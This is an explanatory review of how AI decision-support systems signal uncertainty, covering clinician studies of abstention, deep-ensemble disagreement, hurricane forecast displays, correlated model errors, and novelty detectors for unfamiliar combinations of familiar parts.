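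The evidence is weaker for diagnoses, the main outcome Jabbour and colleagues had registered in advance. Diagnostic accuracy returned almost to its starting level. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, in the same direction as the treatment result, but the rise was not statistically significant. The cases without AI also always came first, so clinicians might have become more reluctant to treat as the survey went on. That seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because missed treatments did not increase for conditions on which the model was right.

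For those conditions, clinicians made the correct treatment decision 76% of the time without AI, 81% when they saw every prediction and 83% in the group with abstention. Overall accuracy, weighted by the 28 withheld predictions and the 107 others, was about 73% without AI, 75% with everything shown and 77% with abstention. Abstention therefore gave the highest overall accuracy despite the extra missed treatments. However, the predictions to withhold were chosen by checking them against the correct answers, which a real system could not do.

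Clinicians who had used a decision-support tool before seemed to cope better. Among these 78, missed treatments rose only from 35% without AI to 37% with abstention, and accuracy returned to its no-AI level of 61%. Among the 181 who had not, missed treatments rose from 30% to 43%, and accuracy recovered only from 52% to 55%, against 64% without AI. Jabbour and colleagues treat this comparison as exploratory and did not test it for significance. Only 37 experienced clinicians were in the group with abstention, and they were more often older, male and physicians. Many had rarely used such tools, so something other than experience may explain the difference.

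### Why the results differ

The most plausible reason is that volunteers saw one output per photograph, while clinicians saw outputs for several conditions at once. A volunteer who learned that the model had deferred had no other output to compare the notice with, and could only take it as a comment on the photograph. A clinician saw the notice for pneumonia next to a score of, say, 85 for heart failure, and could easily attribute the patient's symptoms to heart failure and stop considering pneumonia.

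Expertise explains less than it might seem to. Bondi and colleagues also gave their survey to two specialists who worked with the Serengeti photographs, and both did better when they saw the deferral notice. Two people are too few to settle the matter, but their results give no sign that experts respond badly to abstention itself. In the clinical study, missed treatments rose by about the same amount among physicians as among nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who train for less time.

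The two systems also withheld different kinds of prediction. The camera system deferred on photographs with middling scores, which were hard for people too. The clinical system withheld predictions because they were wrong, whatever their score, so its selection rule was far more accurate than any available to hospitals. It was designed this way so that any remaining problems would come from how people respond to abstention. A real system would also show some wrong predictions and withhold more correct ones.

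The comparisons also differ in what they could detect. Bondi and colleagues used a set of photographs, half of which contained animals, and their accuracy figures count missed animals and false sightings together. If the notice had made people more likely to answer "no animal", they could have missed more animals and reported fewer false sightings with no change in overall accuracy. Their warning that the results may not carry over to other data, uses or levels of expertise seems justified.

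### How clinicians interpreted the missing score

Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the deferral as "no disease". If so, they should have missed more diagnoses and made fewer false ones. Missed diagnoses did rise, and false ones fell from 28% to 21%. But needless treatments stayed at about 40%, which fits the explanation less well. Some clinicians may have treated a condition as a precaution after judging it unlikely, but this can't be confirmed from the figures.

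It is less likely that clinicians in this group simply misunderstood the message, because before continuing they had to select the statement that the tool "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". But recognising the right answer among three options does not prove that they applied it later, when reading a patient's X-ray.

The second explanation is availability bias, the tendency to judge things as more likely when they come to mind easily. The displayed conditions would then seem more likely than the hidden ones, so one might expect more needless treatment for them in the group with abstention. But for conditions the model got right, the rate of needless treatment was 16% in that group and 17% in the group that saw everything. This is only weak evidence against availability bias, because many of those scores came from cases in which the system had withheld nothing. A better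 test would vary the score shown for heart failure while keeping the pneumonia score hidden, and check whether missed pneumonia rose with the heart failure score.

It can also be reasonable to infer something from an abstention. Suppose 30% of patients have pneumonia, and the system abstains on 10% of those who have it and 25% of those who don't. Of 200 patients, it will abstain on about 6 with pneumonia and 35 without, so an abstention lowers the probability of pneumonia from 30% to about 15%. If the rates were reversed, an abstention would raise it to about 52%. The probability stays the same only if the system abstains equally often on patients with and without the disease. Clinicians who are told that the system "may or may not" believe the disease is present have to guess which case applies.

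### Training, wording and choice

Jabbour and colleagues propose formal training to teach clinicians to keep considering a condition when the model defers on it. Experienced clinicians did better, which gives this some support, but nobody has yet shown that training causes the improvement. More direct wording would be easy to test. Unlike "the model defers to you", the message "Pneumonia not assessed: check for it separately" specifies the task that clinicians seemed to neglect. The display could also show the share of past abstentions in which the disease turned out to be present, though that figure may not apply to a novel input.

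Another option is to hide all three scores whenever one is unreliable, so that no patient has some conditions displayed and others missing. However, the 28 withheld predictions came from 23 patients, and hiding all of those patients' scores would also remove 41 other predictions, most of which were right.

Abstention can also affect whether people accept the predictions they do see. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people a series of financial decisions with an AI adviser. For some participants, the adviser gave no advice on two of the first six decisions. Among the 115 who rated their own financial skills highest, this raised acceptance of later advice from 38.2% to 53.3%. Among the rest, it went from 73.4% to 68.1%, a drop that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues' explanation is that confident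 people find it tiring to keep weighing advice against their own view.

In place of the two abstentions, the comparison group received advice to choose a particular good option, even if the participant had already chosen another equally good one. Part of the gain among confident users may therefore come from sparing them pointless advice. The adviser also abstained at random and was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether abstention helps people avoid errors. But like the clinical study, it shows that the same abstention can affect users differently, and that an average over all of them can hide this.

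Operators could also decide for themselves when to see the prediction. Giacchetta and colleagues compared this with their learned policy in two experiments with 545 people. On noisy photographs, people were right 80% of the time when the policy decided and 77% when they decided themselves. On emails, accuracy did not differ significantly. People followed the model's advice on emails 85% of the time when the policy chose when to show it, and 96% when they had asked for it. An operator who has to ask may form an opinion first, but can't know in advance that a prediction will be misleading.

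### Saturated scores never trigger abstention

All these results assume that the system abstains on the right cases. Chow's rule and most selective predictors decide when to abstain from the score alone, so they cannot withhold a novel input's prediction when its score is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the missile detector abstains whenever its best answer has a probability below 0.98. It withholds its calibrated score of 0.95 for one familiar cue but shows its score of 0.99985 for the three cues that never occurred together. To withhold the second score too, it would need a threshold above 0.99985, and it would then withhold nearly everything else as well. The camera system withholds only scores in a middle band, so it also shows predictions for novel inputs that score near 0 or 1.

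*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports tests of 16 image models on satellite photographs with artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clear photographs to 34% under moderate cloud and 15% under heavy cloud. On clear photographs, withholding the least confident 10% of predictions improved the accuracy of the rest. As the damage got worse, this gain fell to zero, and for the most overconfident models the withheld predictions became right more often than the ones shown. Temperature scaling fitted on clear photographs did not fix the confidence scores.

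Cloud and noise expose the same weakness as new combinations of familiar parts, because a rule based only on confidence can't detect confident errors. Rabanser and Papernot found that selective accuracy fell further below its ideal as inputs moved away from the training data, and concluded that abstention needs a separate safeguard to detect that change.

A separately trained selection function does not automatically solve this. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) contrasts the fixed threshold with methods that learn a second function for rejecting inputs. That function is trained on examples, and no examples exist of a combination that has never occurred. In *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023) recognise this problem in learning to defer. The part of the system that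 chooses between person and machine is trained on few unusual cases, so it can't estimate well which would do better on them. Gao and colleagues add a novelty detector that sends such cases to a person.

A novelty score can therefore serve as the trigger, and *Know When to Abstain* (2025) notes that many selection functions already borrow from novelty detection. The system would abstain if confidence was too low or novelty was too high. It would still miss any new combination that the novelty score misses, and it would withhold some good predictions on familiar inputs.

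Gao and colleagues send unfamiliar cases to people because human reasoning often adapts better to them. That assumption is fair for a doctor who can examine the patient, but much less safe for an officer in a bunker whose only evidence comes from the detector. The officer's display should at least show that the sensors have picked up something the system cannot classify, and which sensors they are, because a blank screen would look the same as if nothing had been detected.

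## The case for showing where several models disagree

A rule that abstains on middling scores can't catch an unfamiliar input with a near-certain score, because it uses only one model's score. An ensemble provides scores from several models trained on the same examples. Models that fit those examples equally well can still give very different scores to an input that the examples don't cover. Operators who see a wide spread of scores can tell that the training data give little guidance on that input, which they couldn't tell from a single score.

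Suppose two cues, A and B, always appeared together in the training data of a missile detector. One model computes its log-odds as 6A − 3, a second as 6B − 3 and a third as 3A + 3B − 3, where a cue counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent. All three models give 0.95 when both cues are present and 0.05 when neither is, so we can't tell from the training data which model is right. When cue A appears alone, their scores are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.5.

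### How engineers train a deep ensemble

Researchers had long combined neural networks into ensembles to make predictions more accurate. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed using these ensembles to estimate uncertainty. Each member is an ordinary network, trained with a loss such as cross-entropy. The members usually share an architecture and a training set, but they start from different random weights and receive the examples in different orders. The system runs every member on each new input and averages the scores.

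Nothing in this procedure pushes the members towards different solutions. In the two-cue detector, for example, suppose every member has one adjustable weight for each cue. Cues A and B always appear together in training, so each training step changes both weights by the same amount, and the difference between them stays constant. If all the starting weights are small, every member ends up with both weights near 3 and gives cue A alone a score near 0.5. Deep networks can differ in many more ways, but how much they do differ depends partly on chance.

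### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Entropy measures how uncertain a score is. For a score p it is:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 0 bits when p is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when p is 0.5. A standard formula, which *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) sets out, splits an ensemble's total uncertainty into two parts:

H(average score) = average of the members' own entropies + disagreement

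The average entropy of each member's prediction represents aleatoric uncertainty, which would remain even with unlimited training data, as with a faint shadow that is a tumour half the time. The disagreement between members represents epistemic uncertainty, which should shrink as engineers add relevant training data. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) describes this second part as large when the members disagree and zero when they agree.

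Suppose five models give one input these scores:

| Score | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.081 |
| 0.98 | 0.141 |
| 0.97 | 0.194 |
| 0.10 | 0.469 |
| 0.05 | 0.286 |
| Average: 0.618 | Average: 0.234 |

The average score, 0.618, has an entropy of 0.959 bits. Subtracting the five models' average entropy, 0.234 bits, leaves 0.725 bits of disagreement, about three-quarters of the total. If all five models had given 0.618, the total would still be 0.959 bits, but all of it would come from each model's own uncertainty and none from disagreement.

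An operator could see these two cases in several ways:

| Display | Models split three to two | All five models at 0.618 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 62% | 62% |
| Range | 5% to 99% | 62% to 62% |
| Five marks on a scale | Three at 97–99%, two at 5–10% | Five on top of each other at 62% |

The mean does not show the difference. In the split case, no model gave a score close to 62%, so adding one more model would change the mean noticeably. A sixth model with a score of 0.98 would raise it to 68%, and one with a score of 0.05 would lower it to 52%.

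The range shows that something is wrong but not what. Scores of 0.05, 0.60, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.99 have the same mean and range as the three-to-two split, but three of the five models are merely unsure, and the disagreement among all five is only 0.35 bits. An operator could tell the two cases apart by looking at the five marks, which is the best reason for showing the marks.

The formula has weaknesses too. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) relies on it but accepts that the two kinds of uncertainty often can't be separated cleanly. *Trust Me, I Know the Way* (Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann, 2025) uses a coin to illustrate a deeper problem. One person thinks every degree of bias is equally likely. Another is sure that the coin always lands the same way up, but has no idea which way. It isn't obvious who knows less, yet the formula gives the second person 1 bit of disagreement, the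 maximum, and the first only about 0.28 bits. The figure can therefore be modest despite a great deal of ignorance if the models' scores are spread evenly instead of clustering at opposite extremes.

### Hurricane tracks and the cone of uncertainty

Weather forecasters have long used ensembles, so the best evidence on how people read them comes from storm maps. A forecaster can draw many possible tracks of a hurricane on one map. The US National Hurricane Center instead shows the public a "cone of uncertainty", which widens along the most likely path. It sets the width from its forecast errors over five years, so that the storm's centre should stay inside the cone about two-thirds of the time.

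In a survey of more than 2,800 Floridians, nearly half wrongly assumed that the cone showed every possible hurricane track, according to Skeptical Science's *Building a better hurricane 'cone of uncertainty'*. The mistake matters because the cone is widely used. As Hurricane Irma approached Miami in 2017, the cone map drew more than 70% of page views on the Hurricane Center's website over five days, according to PreventionWeb.

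A forecast cone can also hide a split among forecasts. Witt and Clegg (2021), in *Dynamic Ensemble Visualizations to Support Understanding for Uncertain Trajectories*, point out that the cone for Hurricane Irma did not show that several forecasts had it going up either the east or the west coast of Florida. An average of 62% hides a split among detectors in the same way.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, compared the cone with a set of tracks. In their first experiment, 179 students saw one of the two displays and judged how large or how intense a hurricane would be when it reached an oil rig. Neither display gave any information about size, but 70% of those who saw the cone said it showed the hurricane growing, compared with 39% of those who saw the tracks. Both displays were meant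 to convey that the forecasters became less certain over time. Students who saw the tracks were more likely to say this, but only about half of them did (53%, against 39% of those who saw the cone).

The tracks led students to make a different mistake, treating a sample of possible tracks as a list of the places the storm would hit. In the second experiment, 43 students saw two oil rigs about 100 kilometres apart and chose the one that would suffer more damage. The right answer was always the rig nearer the centre of the forecast. Students wrongly chose the farther rig in 12 of 688 trials when the nearer rig lay on a track, and in 304 of 688 when the farther rig did. A repeat of the experiment that also allowed the answer "equal damage" found the same bias.

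These errors may not be permanent. In three later experiments with 303 novices, Padilla found that the display's design and people's knowledge about it could both influence the errors.

Witt and Clegg replaced the fixed tracks with 18 small squares that moved across the map along different paths. Students who saw the squares set evacuation zones nearly 27 miles wider than with the cone, though the gap narrowed as the forecasts became less certain. In another experiment, students decided whether to evacuate single towns. For towns outside the cone's boundary, they ordered an evacuation 39% of the time with the squares and 8% with the cone. Fixed lines and moving squares led to similar evacuation rates in a further comparison, so the benefit seems to come from showing several paths rather than the motion.

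The extra caution at the edges can come with less caution near the centre. In a related experiment with 40 students, reported in *Dynamic Ensembles versus Cones of Uncertainty*, Witt, Clegg and colleagues found that people evacuated towns near the centre of the forecast 94% of the time with the cone but only 72% with the squares. The rate with the squares fell further as the paths spread out. Witt and colleagues call this potentially undesirable but also partly rational, since a wider spread of paths lowers the risk to any one town. The comparison also somewhat favoured the cone, which stayed on the screen until the student answered, while the squares were visible for only about 0.15 seconds.

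The experiments show that the cone makes risk seem to stop at a line, and that showing several paths makes it seem to fall away gradually. They don't establish which display leads to better evacuation decisions, because the instructions told students that both mistakes were costly but not how costly, and the right threshold under the cost rule depends on how costly each mistake is. Witt, Labe and colleagues (2023), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Hurricane Forecasts with Animated Risk Trajectories*, also tested animated tracks on forecasts with two separate peaks, the pattern that the three-to-two split produces.

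A detector's display would be simpler, with marks on a scale from 0 to 1 instead of lines on a map. But an operator who already suspects an attack might still fixate on the mark at 0.99, just as students mistakenly fixated on the track that touched an oil rig.

### Advice from three or five AI systems

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, tested how people use several conflicting predictions. In their first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions. Depending on their group, they judged whether a stranger earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years or would want a second date. They answered alone, saw advice from one, three or five AI systems, then answered again. Each system was a decision tree, a simple model that reaches a prediction through a series of questions about the case, and each was right on exactly 70% of the cases. A language model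 turned the main reasons for each prediction into a short explanation.

People were right about 64% of the time before they saw any advice. They did better with advice from three systems than from one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task (a median of 68% against 64%). The number of systems made no significant difference on the reoffending task, and five systems were not significantly better than one on any task.

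The split among the five systems mattered more than the number of systems. The table shows how often people who initially disagreed with the majority switched to its answer.

| Task | All five agree | Four to one | Three to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 88% | 74% | 30% |
| Reoffending | 67% | 38% | 21% |
| Dating | 65% | 42% | 28% |

The advice improved accuracy on all three tasks when the systems split four to one, but on none when they split three to two. Confidence also fell after a three-to-two split on the income and reoffending tasks, which is a sensible reaction. The worked example above has a three-to-two split, with three scores near 1 and two near 0, so it might make an operator more cautious but no more accurate.

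When one of three systems disagreed with the other two, people trusted their own first answer more, whether or not it was right. People who had started with the right answer kept it only 21% of the time on income, 42% on reoffending and 32% on dating when all three systems were wrong. When only two were wrong, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time. But disagreement also made people reject good advice. On income, people who had started with the wrong answer accepted a correct majority 90% of the time if it was unanimous and 46% if it was not.

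Tsuchiya and Baba's participants were not experts, and they saw verdicts and explanations instead of scores. The cases were of a familiar kind, so a split was not a sign of novelty. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) describes an experiment with medical experts in time-critical emergencies, in which the conflict was between the AI's recommendation and the expert's first decision. Experts made better decisions when shown a summary of the patient's information with a recommendation than when they had no AI, but the summary alone had no significant effect on diagnostic accuracy. Conflicting recommendations often prompted experts to reconsider decisions they had made on limited information, although some still decided wrongly after receiving a correct recommendation. Disagreement can therefore help a skilled person who can return to other evidence.

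### When the models are wrong together

Unanimous advice influenced Tsuchiya and Baba's participants most, and how much weight it deserves depends on whether the models' errors are independent. If five models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a unanimous answer is right 98.6% of the time. If the five are copies of one another, they are always unanimous and still right only 70% of the time. The operator sees five marks in the same place in both cases. An operator who treats the copies' agreement as independent evidence makes the same mistake as the missile detector that multiplied the evidence from three cues with a single cause.

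Models trained on the same data often make the same errors, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) reports strongly correlated errors between two neural networks trained on the same tables of data. Language models from different companies show the same tendency. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models agreed more on wrong answers if they shared a developer or a basic architecture, and also if both were more accurate. Two models with no publicly known connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Operators using more accurate models may therefore face fewer errors, but disagreement between the models may be less likely to reveal those that remain.

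Checking where two models disagree can miss most errors. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) examines probes, small classifiers that read the internal activity of a language model. When probes were compared in pairs, the two disagreed on an average of only 39% or 43% of the more accurate probe's errors, depending on the type of probe. On the rest, both gave the same wrong answer.

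When more models are compared, at least one usually disagrees. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a multiple-choice test in which the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. The paper attributes this gap to correlated errors, though weaker models outvoting the best one could produce part of it. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so in about 90% of the cases where the vote was wrong, at least one of the 15 had the right answer. Showing all 15 answers would have revealed this disagreement, which the vote concealed. But disagreement is a useful warning only if it is much rarer when the majority is right, and these figures don't show whether it is.

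Models can also learn the same shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but not elsewhere. Wimmer and colleagues trained ensembles of three networks to sort handwritten digits into three groups: 1 to 3, 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. In some versions they coloured each image according to its group, and in others they added a single coloured pixel. They tested the networks on zeros, a digit that none of them had seen. Only the training data varied between versions.

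When a strong colour shortcut was available, the members gave confident and conflicting answers, and disagreement came close to its maximum. Without any shortcut, the results were mixed, and the members fully disagreed on only a few of the zeros. An operator would have seen rather weak evidence that these images were novel. When every training image contained the single pixel, the members disagreed somewhat at first but began to agree again later in training. Wimmer and colleagues accept that the members may not conflict if they all settle on the same shortcut. The plots cover only the least confident fifth of predictions, and the ensembles were small, so these results are better evidence that disagreement varies than of how often it fails.

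### Training the models to differ

If ordinary training leaves too much agreement, engineers can reward disagreement. *Agree to Disagree* (2022) adds a term to the loss of each new member:

loss on the training examples + α × agreement with earlier members on unlabelled inputs

The unlabelled inputs come from outside the training data, and nobody needs to know their correct answers. The number α sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the first member of the missile ensemble relies entirely on cue A, and some of the unlabelled inputs show A without B. A new member can lower its loss by relying on B instead, which still fits every training example. The two members then give an input with only cue A scores of 0.95 and 0.05, whereas two ordinary members might both have given it 0.95.

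*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (2020) explains that the models in an ensemble must disagree enough to detect novel inputs, but not so much that they raise false alarms on familiar ones. This is difficult because a batch of unlabelled inputs usually contains both kinds. The paper's method limits how closely each model can fit the batch, so that the models still agree on the familiar inputs. Earlier methods that worked with deep networks produced too little disagreement on novel inputs and detected them less well.

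Later methods need less extra data. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) presents a version that needs no separate set of novel inputs. *Breaking Diversity Collapse in Spiking Pseudo-Ensembles for Efficient OOD Detection* (2026) describes a system for satellite images that creates novel inputs by blurring about 30% of the training images. The ensemble's members learn the correct labels for the clear images and learn to disagree on the blurred ones.

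These methods have made ensembles more sensitive to novel inputs, but only to the extent that the training inputs resemble those that arrive later. Models trained to differ on blurred pictures may still agree on a sharp picture of familiar objects in a new combination. The training also changes what the marks on the display mean. If engineers trained a model to contradict the others on strange inputs, its score of 0.05 is not independent evidence that no missile is present, and the average of the five scores is not a sensible probability. It would be more honest to show the disagreement as a novelty flag than as five independent estimates.

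Another approach is to give the models different evidence. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which people see two AI evaluations of the same item, one labelled as based on a photograph and the other as based on a list of specifications. Two models that don't share inputs are less likely to be wrong for the same reason. For the missile officer, a model that used only ground radar would be a better check on the satellite detector than four more models trained on the satellite's images.

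### What an ensemble costs

An ensemble of five full networks needs about five times the training, memory and computation of a single network. If the five run in parallel, the operator need not wait longer, but a small device such as a satellite or a drone may not have room for them. Training the networks to disagree adds computation and can lengthen training. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* says the earlier method compares every pair of members on every unlabelled input, or 10 pairs for five members and 45 for ten. *Something for (almost) nothing* (2023) notes that *Agree to Disagree* adds members one at a time, so engineers can't train them all at once, and proposes a method that trains each member independently.

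Pseudo-ensembles need much less computation than ensembles of separate models. The blurred-image system has one shared network with several output layers, or heads, each of which makes its own prediction. Ordinary training tends to make the heads alike, so the system's designers train them to differ. The heads also all use the same features, so none can recover information that the shared network has discarded.

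## Which signals react to new combinations of familiar parts

A separate warning, a withheld prediction or a spread of scores can help with a new combination of familiar parts only if the signal behind it reacts to that combination. Researchers usually test these signals on new classes, such as dogs for a network trained on cats and trucks. A dog differs from a cat in its parts as well as their arrangement, so a signal that works well on new classes may not react at all when every part is familiar.

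### Scores that register missing features

In *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, Dietterich and Guyer (2022) tried to explain why a simple novelty score works so well. The score is the network's highest logit, and a low value suggests that the image is novel. Earlier researchers had found that it detected new classes about as well as more elaborate distance and density methods. Dietterich and Guyer hypothesized that the score mainly detects the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. For example, an electric unicycle activates few of the features that count towards "bicycle" or "car", so all the logits are low, even though the network has no feature for unicycles.

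In a network trained on six of the ten classes in CIFAR-10, images from known classes strongly activated about ten features on average, and images from new classes about six. Dietterich and Guyer then trained a network on eight kinds of object, including boats and dogs, and tested it on seven others, including buses and cats. They blurred the object in each photograph of a known kind to identify the features that responded to the object and not just to the background. In the novel image with the lowest top logit, weak responses from features that normally count towards the predicted class lowered the logit by 6.2, while all the other features that reacted to blurring lowered it by only 1.3.

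The first group of features accounted for nearly all the variation in the novelty score across 857 novel images. The novel images that scored as least novel activated those features more strongly than the average known image did. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this problem the "familiarity trap", in which networks tend to confuse new categories with very similar known ones with high confidence.

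A new combination of familiar features is an extreme case, because no familiar feature is missing. The three missile cues together produce higher log-odds than any one of them, so the combination looks more familiar than anything in the training data. This is only a prediction from the hypothesis. Dietterich and Guyer excluded photographs with several objects from their second experiment.

*Don't Miss Out on Novelty* (Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2023) adds a score that measures novelty more directly. The method uses a type of network whose calculation for any one image reduces to a single set of weights on the input. The less those weights resemble the image, the less of it the network has accounted for. Adding the score cut missed anomalies by up to 40%.

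The gain looks smaller on AUROC, the chance that a novel input gets a higher novelty score than a familiar one (guessing gives 50%). The paper reports an average of 95.3% across eight image collections, but its eight results average 94.6%, compared with 93.9% for the best earlier method. The extra score should help with a strange object, but probably not with three familiar cues, because the network can account for each of them.

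### Information that the weights suppress

In *COSTARR*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) propose why logits depend so heavily on familiar features. For any one class, training sets many of the last layer's weights close to zero because the corresponding features matter only for other classes. A novel input may activate those features in unusual ways, but the small weights remove nearly all trace of this activity from the class's logit. According to their attenuation hypothesis, a good novelty score should use the features both before and after the weights suppress them.

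Their method, also called COSTARR, makes one list of the raw features and another of the same features multiplied by the predicted class's weights. It joins the two lists and compares them with the average for training images of that class. If c is the cosine of the angle between them and λ is the highest logit, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, then:

familiarity = λ × (1 + c) / 2

For one ImageNet class, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for confidently misclassified novel ones. The average COSTARR scores, 0.65 and 0.37, separated the two groups much more clearly.

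Rabinowitz and colleagues tested five networks on four collections of novel images, with thresholds chosen in advance on other data. COSTARR had the highest accuracy in all 20 comparisons, though often by a small margin. On a collection carefully checked for overlap with ImageNet, its accuracy in one modern network was 0.788, against 0.758 for the best earlier method. In another modern network, it was 0.756 against 0.755.

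The evidence for the hypothesis is mixed. In an older network, performance collapsed when the method used only the weighted features, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the modern network with the larger gain, the weighted features alone did almost as well as both lists (0.807 versus 0.812 on a related measure).

All these tests used new classes. COSTARR might also detect a new combination if one part belongs to another class. The features for a teapot's spout, for example, may have little weight for "cup", but they would still change the raw list for a cup with a spout. COSTARR would fail on the missile example. If each cue appeared alone and equally often in training, the average launch has a third of each cue. The cosine is then 0.58 for one cue and exactly 1 for all three, because the combination points in the same direction as the average. With λ at its maximum in both cases, the familiarity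 scores are 0.79 for one cue and 1 for all three, so COSTARR would rate the unseen combination as a perfect example of a launch.

### Checking composition in factory images

Researchers in industrial inspection have tested composition more directly. *UniSLAD* (2026) describes a standard benchmark, MVTec LOCO, with 3,644 images of products, some with structural faults, such as scratches and dents, and some with logical faults, such as a missing or misplaced object. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) defines logical faults as breaking rules about the presence, number, position or combination of parts. Logical faults are close to new combinations of familiar parts, since every part can be flawless.

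*Towards Training-free Anomaly Detection with Vision and Language Foundation Models* (2025) compares two checks, each using only four normal images as references. One compares small patches of the image with normal patches, and the other compares the image's overall composition with that of normal images. The figures are AUROC scores.

| Check | Structural faults | Logical faults |
|---|---|---|
| Patches | 87.3% | 67.6% |
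| Composition | 58.0% | 78.2% |
| Both | 85.8% | 82.0% |

Methods with more training data do better. *SALAD* (Fučka, Zavrtanik and Skočaj, 2025) models a map of which part appears where in the image and reaches 96.1% on the whole benchmark. *Template-Based Feature Aggregation Network for Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2026) lists an older generative model at 65.9% on logical faults. That model does not compute a density, so its result is only weak evidence about density methods.

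Composition checks can also worsen results where they aren't needed. On a second benchmark with mostly structural faults, the system in *Training-Free Logical and Structural Anomaly Detection via Calibrated Fusion* (2026) reached 99.1% without its composition checks and 78.4% with them. These checks can also miss the relation that matters. *TMUAD* (2025) describes a failure on a tray that had the normal number of pins and compartments but two pins in one compartment.

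### Scoring the parts and their arrangement

Liu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, apply both kinds of check to photographs of everyday objects. They explain why common scores miss an odd arrangement of valid parts, such as a cup with its handle on the inside. A whole-image score compresses the picture into one list of features, in which a few easily recognised parts dominate and much of the arrangement is lost. A patch-based method scores each small square separately, and each square of the cup looks normal.

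Their detector, CoOD, needs no further training. A language model lists the visible parts of each class, such as a cup's body and handle. CLIP, a network that matches images with text, helps to locate each part, and the software blurs everything else so that it has less influence. The part score is:

part score = P(class) × average of P(part)

P(class) is the probability that the whole image shows the class, and P(part) is the probability that a located region shows the expected part. A bird with unfamiliar plumage gets a low P(part), but a cup with a misplaced handle may get a high one, because its body and handle both look right.

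The consistency score checks the arrangement. The software chooses a few points on each part and pairs them with the most similar points in a sample of training images. It then shifts, rotates and stretches one layout to fit the other, and keeps the training image with the closest fit. If paired points have similarity s and lie a distance d apart after the fit, then:

consistency score = average of s × e^(−d²)

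Suppose 12 points on a cup each have a similarity of 0.9. If they all line up perfectly, the consistency score is 0.9. If the four points on the handle are 1.5 units from the points they are matched to, the score falls to 0.63, although every part is as familiar as before. CoOD adds a weighted version of this score to the part score and treats a low total as a sign of novelty.

Liu and colleagues used two tests of how scores react to the arrangement of parts. First, they had an image generator draw objects with one part in either a normal or an impossible position, and removed images in which the part itself looked substantially different. Second, they grouped related ImageNet classes, such as unicycles, tricycles and mountain bikes, and treated each class in turn as familiar and the rest of its group as novel. The table compares CoOD with other scores by AUROC. In the "unrelated photographs"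 test, the familiar images are from ImageNet and the novel ones show scenes, textures, plants and animals.

| Score | Unrelated photographs | New bird species | Related objects | Misplaced parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top class score | 90.2% | 75.4% | 68.8% | 54.5% |
| Highest logit | 84.6% | 77.5% | 68.3% | 59.6% |
| ViM (unusual features plus logits) | 61.9% | 63.4% | 55.6% | 76.3% |
| COOK (ensemble-based) | 90.8% | 75.6% | 56.3% | 58.3% |
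| CoOD | 96.2% | 95.2% | 75.4% | 94.2% |

The top class score helps detect unrelated photographs but is close to chance when only the arrangement of familiar parts is new, as the familiarity hypothesis predicts. ViM does better on misplaced parts than on any other kind of input, so a network's features can preserve some information about arrangement that its logits do not show.

CoOD would perform less well in use than its 94.2% suggests. At a threshold that 95% of familiar images passed, 46.4% of the objects with misplaced parts and 66.7% of the related objects also passed. The full method processes 1.5 images a second, compared with 89 for the top class score. A faster version processes 85, but its AUROC on misplaced parts is 81.1%.

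The impossible positions are also an easier test, because a class such as "cup" has a normal layout to compare them with. A laptop and a drill in a suitcase have no fixed layout, nor do three cues in a missile-warning image. Liu and colleagues did not test combinations of separate objects.

### Objects that rarely occur together

*Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (Dai, Chen and Yu, 2026) presents OCO, a method that looks for unusual combinations of objects. OCO separates an image into six components, called slots, and assigns each slot to a known class, which gives a pattern such as four "dog" slots and two "cat" slots. It records every mixed pattern in the training images, then sorts each new image into one of three groups: all slots in one class, a mixed pattern seen in training, or a mixed pattern not seen in training.

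A standard network trained to recognize dogs but not sharks gave a confidence of 52.9% for a picture of a dog and a shark in the sea. Combining the slots reduced this to 20.8%. In a larger test, 54.9% of familiar images had a mixed pattern found in the training data, while 67.9% of photographs from a collection of plants and animals had a new one. OCO's average AUROC over five collections of novel images was 86.0% with one type of network and 87.8% with another. The best earlier methods reached 83.9% and 87.0%, respectively.

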